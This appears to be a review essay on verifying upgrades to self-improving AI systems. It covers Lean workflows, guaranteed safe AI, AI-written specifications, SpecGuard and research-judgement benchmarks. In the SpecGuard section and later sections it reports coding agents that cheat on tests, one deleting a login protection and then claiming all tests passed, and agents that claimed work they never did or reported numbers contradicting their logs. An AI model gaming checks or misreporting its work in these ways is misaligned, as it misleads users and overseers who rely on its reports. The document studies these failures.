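*Second-Order Problem Solving for Recursive Self-Improvement in Formal Verification* (Jiang, Vempaty and Jagmohan, 2026) studies systems in which each answer has a strict check but each upgrade does not. A language model repeatedly edited a workflow for writing proofs in Lean. The edits changed, for example, how the workflow looked up earlier theorems and when it tried again. No edit could make Lean accept a false proof, but an edit could easily make the workflow solve fewer problems. Of 79 edits that the researchers could evaluate, 27 lowered the pass rate.

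Jiang and colleagues describe how an editor can keep adjusting a workflow without fixing its real fault. In their example, a proof fails because a useful theorem is missing, so the editor sets the workflow to retrieve 20 theorems at a time. The next attempt fails because 20 theorems don't fit into the model's input. The editor reduces the number to 15, which leaves out a theorem the proof needs, then tries 18 and runs out of space again. The real fault is that the workflow ranks useful theorems too low. When the editor had to investigate such causes before changing anything, the final workflow solved 71.2 per cent of the test problems in Lean, compared with 49.4 per cent for ordinary editing and 29.4 per cent at the start. These gains are large, but they were measured on 48 chosen problems, and the pass rate is a proxy score with the same weaknesses as any other.

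Most questions have no checker, and some have one for only part of the answer. Suppose a driver has to visit 50 towns and a system proposes a route. A program can easily check that the route visits every town and is 2,000 kilometres long. Checking that no shorter route exists is much harder, although the system could supply a proof along with the route. To check whether the driver should be visiting those towns, a program would need a definition of what makes one list of towns better than another, and nobody has such a definition for a general reasoner. Without it, the wrapper must either pass on unchecked answers or refuse to answer.

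### Limits on the whole system

Seshia and colleagues would specify the behaviour of a whole car instead of a component such as its pedestrian detector. They argue that it should be straightforward to require that a moving car keep a minimum distance from any object. This requirement doesn't mention any component that uses machine learning. It also doesn't depend on what the objects are, so the car can use distance sensors to check whether it complies.

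A simplified case shows how a proof could work. A car travels along a straight road at no more than 20 metres per second and must stop at least 2 metres from any stationary obstacle. Its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second, and they take half a second to engage. In that half-second it travels up to 10 metres, and braking takes up to

20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres.

If a small, trusted controller starts braking whenever the gap falls to 52 metres, the car always stops in time. The proof of this doesn't depend on the planner that normally drives the car. The planner can be a neural network that nobody understands, and engineers can replace it without redoing the proof.

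The proof depends on E. It assumes that the road is dry, that the sensors detect every obstacle at 52 metres or more, and that obstacles don't move towards the car. On a wet road where the brakes slow the car by 4 metres per second every second, stopping takes 60 metres and the car hits the obstacle. Seshia and colleagues therefore want a system to identify the assumptions on which its guarantee rests and monitor them as it runs. A car that detected the loss of grip could slow to 18 metres per second, a speed at which it can stop in just under 50 metres. They also want people to be able to understand the assumptions, so that the car can explain why it may be unable to keep its distance. They report that researchers have extracted such assumptions in simple cases, but that the method needs more work to be practical.

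An upgrade can satisfy such a limit and reason much worse than its predecessor. Suppose the old planner finds the quickest way to the hospital, and the new one drives round the block until the battery runs out. The controller keeps the car a safe distance from obstacles in both cases, so both planners pass. A planner that never leaves the garage also passes, since the requirement applies only to a moving car. Designers could add that the car must arrive within an hour, which rules out circling the block or staying in the garage, but then a planner that takes 59 minutes is as acceptable as one that takes 20. They could keep adding requirements, but to express that one planner is better than another, they would have to specify which journeys matter and how to weigh speed against comfort or energy use.

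Limits let engineers try an upgrade whose quality nobody can verify. If the trusted controller works, the worst a bad planner can do on this road is waste time. That is valuable when engineers learn how good a planner is mainly by using it. Limits are less reassuring for a system that gives advice, because the harm then depends on what people do with the advice, and no controller stands between the advice and their actions.

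Seshia and colleagues still see a use for component specifications. To test a learned component, they suggest *specification mining*, which infers a likely specification from the component's observed behaviour. An approximate specification can direct testers towards suspicious cases. But if it were used as a standard for upgrades, it would preserve the old version's mistakes, as an equivalence check does.

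### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach to very capable systems. It combines a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification that defines which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification. These are the E, Φ and verifier of ordinary formal verification, but E now has to describe whatever part of the world the system can affect. One example is a DNA synthesis machine with a guarantee that the risk of harmful applications stays below a conservative bound. Two years later, the proposal is still mainly a research programme. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026), which applies a related idea to faulty programming tasks, describes the proposal as position work.

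Critics point out that existing proofs cover little. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to show that the landing software wouldn't fail because of certain internal faults, but nobody proved that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and the critics cite an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the chance of failure only from 50 to 40 per cent.

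They consider the world model an even greater obstacle. Proving that an arbitrary piece of DNA is harmless would require predicting what it does inside a human body. One of the most advanced simulations of a cell, from 2022, covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell with two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated. Misinformation is no easier, because a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone posts it out of context, and a chatbot's designers can't know where its answers will end up. The critics accept that AI will help with proofs but doubt that it will soon help with models and specifications, where they think most of the difficulty lies.

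A proof is about a machine described in symbols. Even if the model is good, someone still has to establish that the physical machine matches that description, down to its wiring. People who use a chatbot over the internet have no way to do this.

A defender of the proposal replied that the critics had refuted claims the proposal doesn't need. For example, it would be useful to prove that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain known pathogens, even without a proof that everything it makes is harmless. The defender's other examples are a machine that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI hardware that works only in a permitted place or for a limited time.

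The reply is persuasive for properties like these. Let L be a list of dangerous sequences, and require that

for every order s, if s contains 50 or more consecutive letters from a sequence in L, the machine refuses s.

Checking this means comparing strings, without simulating anyone's cells. But the specification captures only the narrow intention of refusing listed sequences. It is too weak to capture "makes nothing harmful", because it permits a dangerous virus that isn't on the list, and a listed one ordered in pieces of 49 letters. The critics are still right about the broad property, and their point about matching the machine to its description applies to the narrow one too.

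Narrowing a property works for safety because each known danger that engineers rule out makes the machine safer. Improvement is harder to divide into narrow properties. A new system could pass a gate with a hundred narrow requirements on what it must not do, and there would still be no evidence that it reasons better.

### Specifications written by AI

Someone still has to write Φ for the checkers and limits above, and language models may be able to do much of that work. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well they do it, using 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. In each task, a model reads a problem in ordinary English and writes a formal specification for Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs. One part of the specification defines which inputs are valid, and the other defines which outputs are correct.

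Specifications for Verus are logical formulas, which normally can't run as programs. Agarwal and colleagues extended Verus to make specifications executable, then tried each one on four kinds of test case. They illustrate these with a version of the leftmost-position problem.

| Test case | A faithful specification | Consequence of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Valid input | accepts it | A verified program may fail on inputs that users give it |
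| Invalid input | rejects it | A correct program may fail verification because of inputs it will never receive |
| Valid input, correct output | accepts the output | A correct program may fail verification |
| Valid input, wrong output | rejects the output | A wrong program may pass verification |

Some of the cases are official contest tests, and others come from "hacks", inputs that competitors devise to break each other's programs. The hacks exposed errors that the official tests had missed.

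The strongest model in the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 77.8 per cent of the tasks, or about 452. Other leading models passed 51.1 to 57.8 per cent, and open-source models passed 21.5 to 25.5 per cent. The models often failed to specify problems for which they could write a correct program. Writing a specification can be harder because it has to separate all the correct outputs from all the wrong ones, while a program needs to produce only one correct output for each input.

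Newer models may well do better. But Agarwal and colleagues found that scores fell steadily as they added more tests and more varied ones, so some specifications that passed may still be wrong in ways no test revealed. When they asked a language model to judge the specifications instead, it missed 26 per cent of the failures that the tests caught.

### Comparing intentions with tests

Biyani and Dvijotham instead use generated specifications to find programming tasks whose tests contradict their descriptions. Coding agents often cheat on such tasks. In one case, a corrupted test led an agent to delete a line that protected users' login sessions, although its instructions were to keep that protection. The agent then reported that all the tests passed.

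SpecGuard tries to detect the contradiction before an agent starts work:

1. One agent reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes a specification in Lean that can run as a program.
2. Another agent translates the tests into Lean without correcting them.
3. A third connects the two, so that each test applies to the specification.
4. Lean checks a proof that no program f can satisfy both the specification and the tests.

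For example, the description may require halves to round up, so that f(2.5) = 3, while a test requires f(2.5) = 2. No function can return both values. Lean can confirm this with a simple calculation once the description and the test are formalised, but formalising them is the hard part.

The researchers corrupted the tests of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of repairs to Python projects. SpecGuard detected up to 72.8 per cent of the resulting conflicts and proved up to 51.1 per cent, depending on the language model it used. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it wrongly reported no conflict in 8.1 per cent of cases, compared with 39.8 per cent when the same model judged each task without SpecGuard. Part of this difference arises because SpecGuard gave no verdict in 34.9 per cent of cases, while the model alone always gave one. SpecGuard also raised false alarms on 6.0 per cent of tasks with uncorrupted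 tests, compared with 2.3 per cent for the model alone. Of 22 conflicts that arose naturally in public software projects, SpecGuard detected nine and proved eight.

Biyani and Dvijotham checked 60 of the Lean certificates by hand and judged 52 faithful. In the other eight, Lean may have validly proved the wrong statement. Biyani and Dvijotham state that a certificate shows only that the two formalisations conflict, and that someone must separately establish that both formalisations represent the original task.

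The intended behaviour was hard to formalise for several reasons. Sometimes the description didn't specify what the program should do in the tested case, so "inconclusive" was the right verdict. Some tests checked requirements that the description never mentioned, or relied on data prepared by other parts of the test suite. Complicated algorithms were difficult to restate in Lean, and in some cases the agents couldn't connect the specification with the tests. When SpecGuard received the original tests as well as the corrupted ones, the share of conflicts it proved with GPT-5.6 Sol rose to 67.0 per cent, so much of the difficulty lay in matching the two formalisations. SpecGuard also covers only behaviour that can be expressed as a relation between inputs and outputs, which excludes tasks about side effects or concurrency.

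The audit of SWE-bench Verified found many tests that reject correct solutions. A tool like SpecGuard could improve test-based gates by finding some of these tests before they affect which upgrades a gate accepts. Biyani and Dvijotham mention a closely related 2026 project by other researchers, SWE-Proof, which generates formal specifications for SWE-bench tasks and uses them to verify proposed repairs.

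### Test cases for "reasons better"

All of this research relies on tasks for which people already agree, at least roughly, on the right behaviour, and researchers use that agreement to tell when a specification is wrong. Codeforces problems come with official tests and years of attempts to break wrong solutions. SpecGuard treats the task description as authoritative, and the researchers know where the conflicts are because they put them there.

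A language model asked to formalise "reasons better" could easily write a formula. The formula might be an average over ten thousand problems, with a time limit and a scoring rule, and it might have no technical faults. To test whether it was faithful, someone would need pairs of systems, each pair with an agreed label of "improvement" or "no improvement", as the counterpart of the four kinds of test case.

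Some pairs are easy to label. A prover that finds the same proofs in half the time is an improvement, and one that starts to accept invalid proofs is not. These cases would expose a badly wrong formula, but many different formulas would label them correctly and still give different results for the system that gains 20 points in algebra and loses 30 in geometry. People would label that pair differently depending on what they need the system for. An upgrade that introduces new concepts is even harder to label, because the labellers may not understand them. Labels from a second language model would reflect that model's output rather than agreement among people, and the judge in Verus-SpecGym missed a quarter of the failures even where a right answer existed.

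AI can still help people choose. It could work out what each candidate formula implies and show the designers before they adopt one. For instance, one formula might allow a trade of geometry for algebra that another would rule out. A designer who has never thought about how much weight geometry should get may see at once that a particular trade is unacceptable. Each such judgement eliminates some formulas, much as a hack eliminates a faulty specification on Codeforces. This method works only for trades that someone thinks to examine and that the designers understand well enough to judge.

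## Whether the unspecified part grows with capability

Designers can reject a formula for "better" when they see that it allows a trade they would never accept. As systems become more capable, though, designers may understand fewer of the trades they have to judge. The *unspecified remainder* of an upgrade is the part of what makes it good for which there is no formal statement to check. The claim that this remainder grows with capability can mean three things:

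- more properties lack a formal statement;
- a larger share of an upgrade's value lies in those properties;
- mistakes about those properties become harder to notice.

If a theorem prover starts to suggest conjectures as well as prove them, the new ability adds a property that nobody has formally specified, which is how interesting a conjecture is. But if mathematicians ignore the suggestions, hardly any of the prover's value depends on that property. And if the conjectures are about familiar numbers, a mathematician can spot a dull one at a glance.

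Counting properties is not very useful because the total depends on how one divides them. "Gives good advice" is one property, or fifty if each topic counts separately. The share of an upgrade's value that a gate can't check matters more, and so does whether anyone will notice when that part goes wrong.

Unnoticed mistakes can increase even while a system makes fewer mistakes. Suppose a system makes 10 bad choices a year about what to investigate, and its users catch 8 of them. After an upgrade it makes only 5, but these concern a field its users barely understand, so they catch only 1. The number of unnoticed bad choices rises from 2 to 4.

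### Every predictor fails on some sequence

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) shows that powerful predictors must be complicated, and that above a certain level of power no proof can certify them. This looks like a proof that the unspecified part must grow with capability.

The task is to predict endless sequences of 0s and 1s that some program can generate. A *predictor* is a program that, given any finite string of bits, outputs a guess at the next bit and halts. It may use any finite amount of time and memory. It *learns* a sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on. Complexity again means Kolmogorov complexity. For a sequence, this is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. For a predictor p, it is written K(p) and is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the same guesses as p.

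The argument has four steps:

1. Take any predictor p. Ask it to guess the first bit, and write down the opposite. Show it that bit, ask for its next guess, and write down the opposite again. Continue forever.
2. Every guess is wrong, so p never learns this sequence.
3. A program that generates the sequence needs only the code of p and some fixed instructions for running p and reversing its guesses. If those instructions take c bits, the complexity of the sequence is at most K(p) + c.
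4. Now suppose that p learns every sequence of complexity up to n. It doesn't learn the sequence from step 1, so that sequence must have complexity greater than n. Therefore n < K(p) + c, which means that K(p) > n − c.

For example, if p guesses 0 at first and then always guesses that the last bit will repeat, the sequence that defeats it is 101010…, which is hardly more complex than p itself. A predictor that guesses that the bits will alternate learns this sequence easily, but some other sequence defeats that predictor.

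If c is 100, a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to 10,000 must have a complexity above 9,900. Letting the predictor toss coins doesn't help. A program can calculate which bit the predictor is less likely to guess and output that bit, which keeps the predictor from doing better than chance.

A simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always guesses 0 eventually learns any sequence of a million random bits followed by zeros. But a predictor that can learn *every* sequence up to a given level of complexity must itself be complex.

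Legg also shows that a predictor of complexity only slightly above n is enough. Its code contains h, the number of programs of up to n bits that generate endless sequences. After seeing k bits, it runs all programs of up to n bits side by side until h of them have each written k + 1 bits. It then copies the next bit from one whose output matches the k bits seen so far. Programs that stop writing eventually fall behind, leaving only the h endless ones, and one of those generates the right sequence.

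Such a predictor exists for every n, but no single program can calculate h for every n. If one could, the predictor would need to store only n, which takes about log₂ n bits, and for large n its complexity would fall below the minimum just proved.

### Powerful predictors that nobody can certify

The same minimum also limits what can be proved. Given a formal system F, such as the standard axioms of set theory, and a fixed n, a program can go through the proofs in F one by one. It stops at the first proof of a statement of the form "p learns every sequence of complexity up to n" and outputs p.

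This search program is short, containing only a description of F, instructions for listing proofs, and the number n. Suppose these take 520 bits when n is 1,000. Any predictor the program outputs then has a complexity of at most about 520, because the program is a description of that predictor. But if the proved statement is true, the predictor's complexity must exceed 900, taking c as 100 again. These can't both be true, so the search never finds a proof. F therefore can't prove that any predictor has this much power, although such predictors exist. The same is true for every larger n, because writing down n takes so few bits.

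Legg estimates that for reasonable choices of F and programming language, the limit is on the order of n = 1,000, or about 125 characters of text. He states the theorem for every consistent F, but a consistent system can still prove false statements, so the search in his proof might output a predictor that lacks the claimed power. The proof works if F proves no false statements about the power of predictors.

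### A limit on proof

The theorem has little bearing on specification. "p learns every sequence of complexity up to n" is an exact statement for every n, and raising n from a thousand to a million makes it only three digits longer. Someone who wants a more powerful predictor can therefore state the requirement exactly, but can't get a proof that a particular program meets it. Legg concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

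The definition omits things that matter, but the omissions are the same at every n. A predictor that makes mistakes for its first trillion bits and none afterwards still counts as having learned. The definition also doesn't specify which sequences are worth predicting.

Even as a limit on proof, the theorem does not rule out provable upgrades. It concerns absolute statements about how much a predictor can learn, whereas a specification can compare an upgrade with the original. Given any predictor p, let the upgrade p′ predict the sequence that defeats p for as long as the observed bits match it, and copy p's guesses once they differ. Then p′ learns every sequence that p learns, plus the one that defeats p. The proof takes a few lines and works however powerful p is.

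So for learning sequences, we can prove that an upgrade loses nothing and gains something, although Leike and Hutter showed that no change in an agent's behaviour can achieve this over all computable environments. But the gain here is a single sequence that people may never encounter, and proving it doesn't help us judge whether p′ is worth having.

The sequences behind Legg's bound are also very unlike anything a real computer could produce. He proves that one short predictor learns every sequence whose first n bits can be written by some program in fewer than 2^n steps, once n is large enough. After 100 bits, however, this predictor has to run all programs of up to 100 bits for 2^101 steps each, or about 6 × 10^60 steps in total. If the measure of complexity includes running time, the original result holds again, and every fast predictor fails on some sequence that is nearly as fast to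 generate. This limits what predictors can do, but it doesn't make "predicts better" harder to define.

### When a test has nothing left to measure

The stronger case for growth concerns an upgrade's value, and it starts with tests that systems have outgrown. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5 per cent when the set appeared in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 per cent in September 2026. The first score is from the original 50 problems and the second from a corrected set of 43, which Epoch published after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch has since declared the tier saturated.

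A gate that relied on this test could now register a gain of at most 2.4 points, so any further improvement would have to be measured some other way.

After one benchmark saturates, further improvement could still show up on other checkable tasks. Mathematics will not run out of harder theorems, and Lean can check a proof of any that someone states formally. So saturation of one benchmark doesn't show that the unspecified part is taking up a larger share of the value. That share would grow only if the abilities a computer can check improved faster than the ones it can't.

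Chen and colleagues report a pattern of this kind in their survey of self-improving systems. They rank the signals that such systems use to tell whether a change has helped:

| Signal | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | proof checker | covers few tasks |
| Execution feedback | test suite | passing doesn't guarantee correctness |
| Learned judge | language model that grades answers | limited by its own competence |
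| Intrinsic signal | the system's confidence in its answer | easiest to game |

Researchers have demonstrated stronger self-improvement with signals higher in this ranking. Chen and colleagues call this a qualitative pattern, "not a measured law". In one experiment they describe, models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds without outside information. The amount that changed from one revision to the next fell by 55 per cent, but a single external check in the third round increased it again.

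Chojecki (2025) explains this mathematically in *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*. A system is sure to improve on average if its combined errors in generating and judging results are small enough. AlphaGo Zero could become superhuman by playing against itself because the rules of Go determine the winner of every game without error. When a model judges its own answers, its judgements tend to be as unreliable as the answers, and improvement usually stalls. But Chojecki defines improvement as a rising score on a fixed set of tasks, so a gain in anything those tasks don't measure wouldn't count.

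If checkable abilities do improve faster, the others will increasingly limit what a system can do. Suppose a research project takes 10 days, with 8 spent on code and proofs and 2 on choosing the question and weighing the evidence. An upgrade makes the code and proofs ten times faster. The project now takes 2.8 days, and the share spent on choosing the question and weighing the evidence has risen from 20 to 71 per cent. Those two tasks are no harder to specify than before, but a further upgrade that doesn't improve them can save at most 0.8 days.

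### Judging a research direction and choosing one

Choosing what to investigate is the usual example of an ability without a checker. Chen and colleagues split it into judging proposed directions and coming up with them. They argue that researchers can build a benchmark for judging, because people can label proposals as good or bad.

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built the *SoundnessBench* benchmark from 1,099 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Reviewers had given 641 papers high scores for soundness and 458 low ones. Ho and colleagues extracted each paper's hypothesis and planned experiments, leaving out the results. Twelve language models then judged whether the experiments could properly test the hypothesis.

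| Instructions to the models | Sound proposals approved | Unsound proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.8% | 74.0% |
| Reject unless clearly strong | 36.2% | 19.9% |

With the standard instructions, the models approved nearly three-quarters of the unsound proposals. Stricter instructions reduced these errors but also led the models to reject most of the sound proposals. The gap between the approval rates for sound and unsound proposals stayed at about 17 points, so on average the models had become stricter without getting better at distinguishing the two.

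The labels are uncertain because the reviewers had seen the results and may have judged a proposal by how it turned out. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 researchers to judge 327 of the proposals without seeing the results. The models still approved 64.8 per cent of those the researchers considered unsound. But only one researcher judged each proposal, and the study doesn't establish how well people do this task. Newer models have since replaced those tested.

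Within the Qwen3.5 family, a model with 2 billion parameters approved 71.8 per cent of sound proposals and 69.0 per cent of unsound ones. For a model with 35 billion parameters, the rates were 92.8 and 80.8 per cent. The larger model was somewhat better at telling the two apart, with a gap of 12 points instead of 3, but as a filter it would let more unsound proposals through. One family of models is weak evidence of a general pattern.

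GPT-5.4 detected blatant flaws but missed many of the subtler ones in real proposals. When Ho and colleagues inserted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment into 100 sound proposals, its approval rate fell from 77 to 1 per cent. If better systems mostly stop making blatant mistakes, their remaining mistakes will be the kind that such a judge misses.

It is harder to test whether a system can come up with directions or notice when an old one is no longer worthwhile. Chen and colleagues point out that a system can have an honest evaluator, detect when its proxy score has gone wrong, and still be "excellent at a question worth abandoning". The automated system in *A-Evolve-Training* stopped relying on its development score, but it didn't assess whether logic puzzles were worth solving.

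Chen and colleagues know of no benchmark for this ability, but they think someone could build one now by giving systems deliberately outdated goals and scoring them on whether they notice. Another possible measure is how often a system drops a line of work while its score is still rising, and whether later events show it was right.

### Good engineering and poor judgement

An agent can do the checkable part of a research project well and the rest poorly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computing power for experiments. The people who wrote the original papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

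The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing machines that kept crashing. The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents started with hypotheses close to those of the original researchers but abandoned them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. The other looked inside a model for signals that its data had changed. After trying a few that didn't work, it concluded that no such signals existed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the resulting paper, called this "a huge leap". No program could have determined how many failures would justify the conclusion.

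Criticism from other AI systems didn't solve the problem. A second AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats even though they needed to redesign the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues caution that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as perceptive.

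The sample was only two papers, and the graders had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the work. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. The study supports the claim that judgement already accounts for much of the value of a research system, at least for questions this open. Kirgis and colleagues add that nobody knows how much of AI development depends on such questions and how much on raising well-defined scores.

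The graders easily noticed the mistakes in these papers because they had spent months on the same questions and understood them better than the agents did. People without that advantage may have to rely on what a system reports about its own work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of the field, describes an analysis of 849 failed runs of coding agents based on ten models. In 641 of them, the agent's final message said that the work was complete. A user can catch this by running the code, but can't check a judgement about which question to pursue that way. And if a system understands a field better than anyone else, no experts can grade it as these graders did.

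### Philosophical judgement

Many philosophical questions can't be settled by a checker or by later events. One example is the dispute over Reverse Bayesianism, the rule that keeps the ratios between the probabilities of old beliefs fixed when someone becomes aware of a new possibility. A proof checker can confirm that each side's conclusions follow from its premises, but the two sides disagree about the premises.

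Suppose an old system defends fixed ratios and its upgrade rejects them, with longer and more careful arguments. To call this an improvement, someone needs a standard:

- Agreement with philosophers won't do, because they disagree, and because a system that reasoned better than they do might reach a conclusion that none of them holds.
- Consistency isn't enough, since both positions can be consistent.
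- Counting the objections that each system answers requires a judge to decide which answers are good.

A gate's inputs depend on the answers to such questions. The utility function u has to specify how much each outcome matters, including how much the interests of people not yet born should count. If the system helps to choose u, an upgrade that changes the system's view on this will also change which later upgrades the gate accepts. If the new view is mistaken, the mistake won't cause any test to fail or any prediction to turn out wrong.

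A more capable reasoner can build a better case for a false conclusion as well as for a true one, and people who can't find the flaw in an argument may take that as evidence that it has none. This is the clearest reason to expect mistakes to become harder to notice. No experiment described here measures the size of this effect, which also depends on the system being worse at finding and pointing out flaws in its own arguments than at building them.

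### How judgements become checkable

However, people have sometimes found an exact definition for something that once seemed a matter of judgement. Before the 1930s, mathematicians had no formal definition of calculating by a fixed procedure. In 1936 Alan Turing defined it with an imaginary machine. Alonzo Church had already proposed a definition that looked very different, but the two cover exactly the same functions. Nobody can prove that a formal definition matches an informal idea, but this agreement persuaded nearly everyone that these definitions did.

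Definitions of "reasons better" could in principle converge too, but the attempts so far, such as average scores, Blackwell's order and logical induction, have not. If several independent definitions began to give the same results, that would be good evidence that the unspecified part was shrinking.

A more modest approach is to make a judgement checkable for one project at a time. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked ten scientists, most of them from United States national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers and set the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. An AI system drafted the detailed checklists, and the scientists made 112 edits to the drafts and the task descriptions. Judging whether a paper is good science then means checking whether it is honest, complete and up to the scientist's standard. A typical condition is that every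 number in the paper must match an entry in the logs.

Nine AI agents each attempted all 15 projects, and their instructions included the conditions. None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed the honesty check, most often because the agent claimed work it had never done or reported numbers that contradicted its own records. Checklists can therefore expose mistakes that readers would miss in a fluent paper.

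The checklists don't cover the whole judgement, however. The scientists still chose the questions, and a paper could meet every condition without contributing much. Another language model, GPT-6 Astra, applied the checklists, so in Chen and colleagues' ranking this is a learned judge with better instructions. Lee and colleagues also included GPT-6 Astra among the contestants, so it graded its own work. It passed the honesty check on 11 of its 15 papers, compared with 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 for Claude Opus 5.5.

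More capable systems may write more of the specifications themselves, as they already do fairly well for programming contest problems. They may also explain their reasoning in steps small enough for a person to check. At a minute per step, a person can check a 1,000-step argument in about 17 hours, even if they could never have found it. This would make mistakes in the steps easier to notice, but every step may be correct even if the system ignored important evidence. Chen and colleagues also warn that a model and a judge with the same weights tend to make the same mistakes, so a system's explanation may leave out whatever its reasoning left out.

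### Waiting for the results

Some judgements can be checked only once the results are in. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) used this to test whether AI agents can tell which experiments are worth running. Six current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, read seven recent papers on language processing. Working both alone and in teams, they proposed five small experiments each time, ranked them, and estimated the chance that each would reach a threshold they had set themselves. Other agents then tried to run all 415 experiments, including the ones ranked last, so that it was possible to check whether an agent had rejected a better experiment than the one it chose.

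Three AI auditors ranked the results by research value. The agents' first choices matched the auditors' favourite more often than random picks would, but Kanke found no evidence that they did better than picking the experiment the agent had written first. The agents' estimates were more accurate than a base rate, though another copy of the same model did about as well after reading only the paper and the five proposals.

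A gate could use this method to test whether a new version has better judgement about experiments than the old one, by measuring how often each version's first choice turns out best. But whether an experiment passes can depend on where the agent sets the threshold. In four of the experiments, agents tested whether a model's own errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. The reviewers read all four results as supporting the idea, but three passed a threshold of 5 percentage points, while the fourth fell short of a threshold of 8. The auditors still had to judge how valuable each result was.

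Results can also take too long to arrive. These experiments ran for at most 45 minutes each, but it may take a decade to learn whether a research direction was worthwhile. Evaluators who must decide on an upgrade this week can use the results of earlier choices, but those help only if the new version faces similar choices. For the philosophical questions, there may never be any results.

### No measurements over time

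No one seems to have measured any of the three kinds of growth over time. Ho and colleagues, Kirgis and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, and Kanke each tested a set of systems once. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* lists several earlier studies in an appendix on tests of research agents "that were run once". FrontierMath scores form a series over time, but they measure an ability that was always checkable.

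Researchers could start a series of measurements by giving each new generation of models the same 327 proposals that experts labelled for SoundnessBench. This would work only while the experts judged better than the models, because the benchmark counts any disagreement with an expert as an error, even if the model is right. If scores stopped rising, the models might have stopped improving, or they might have overtaken the experts.

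Planted flaws avoid this problem, because whoever inserts a flaw knows it is there. If researchers repeated the test with the 100 altered proposals, using subtler flaws and both human and AI judges, they could see whether mistakes become harder to notice as the work becomes more advanced. But they could plant only flaws they understood, so the test would not cover mistakes beyond human understanding.
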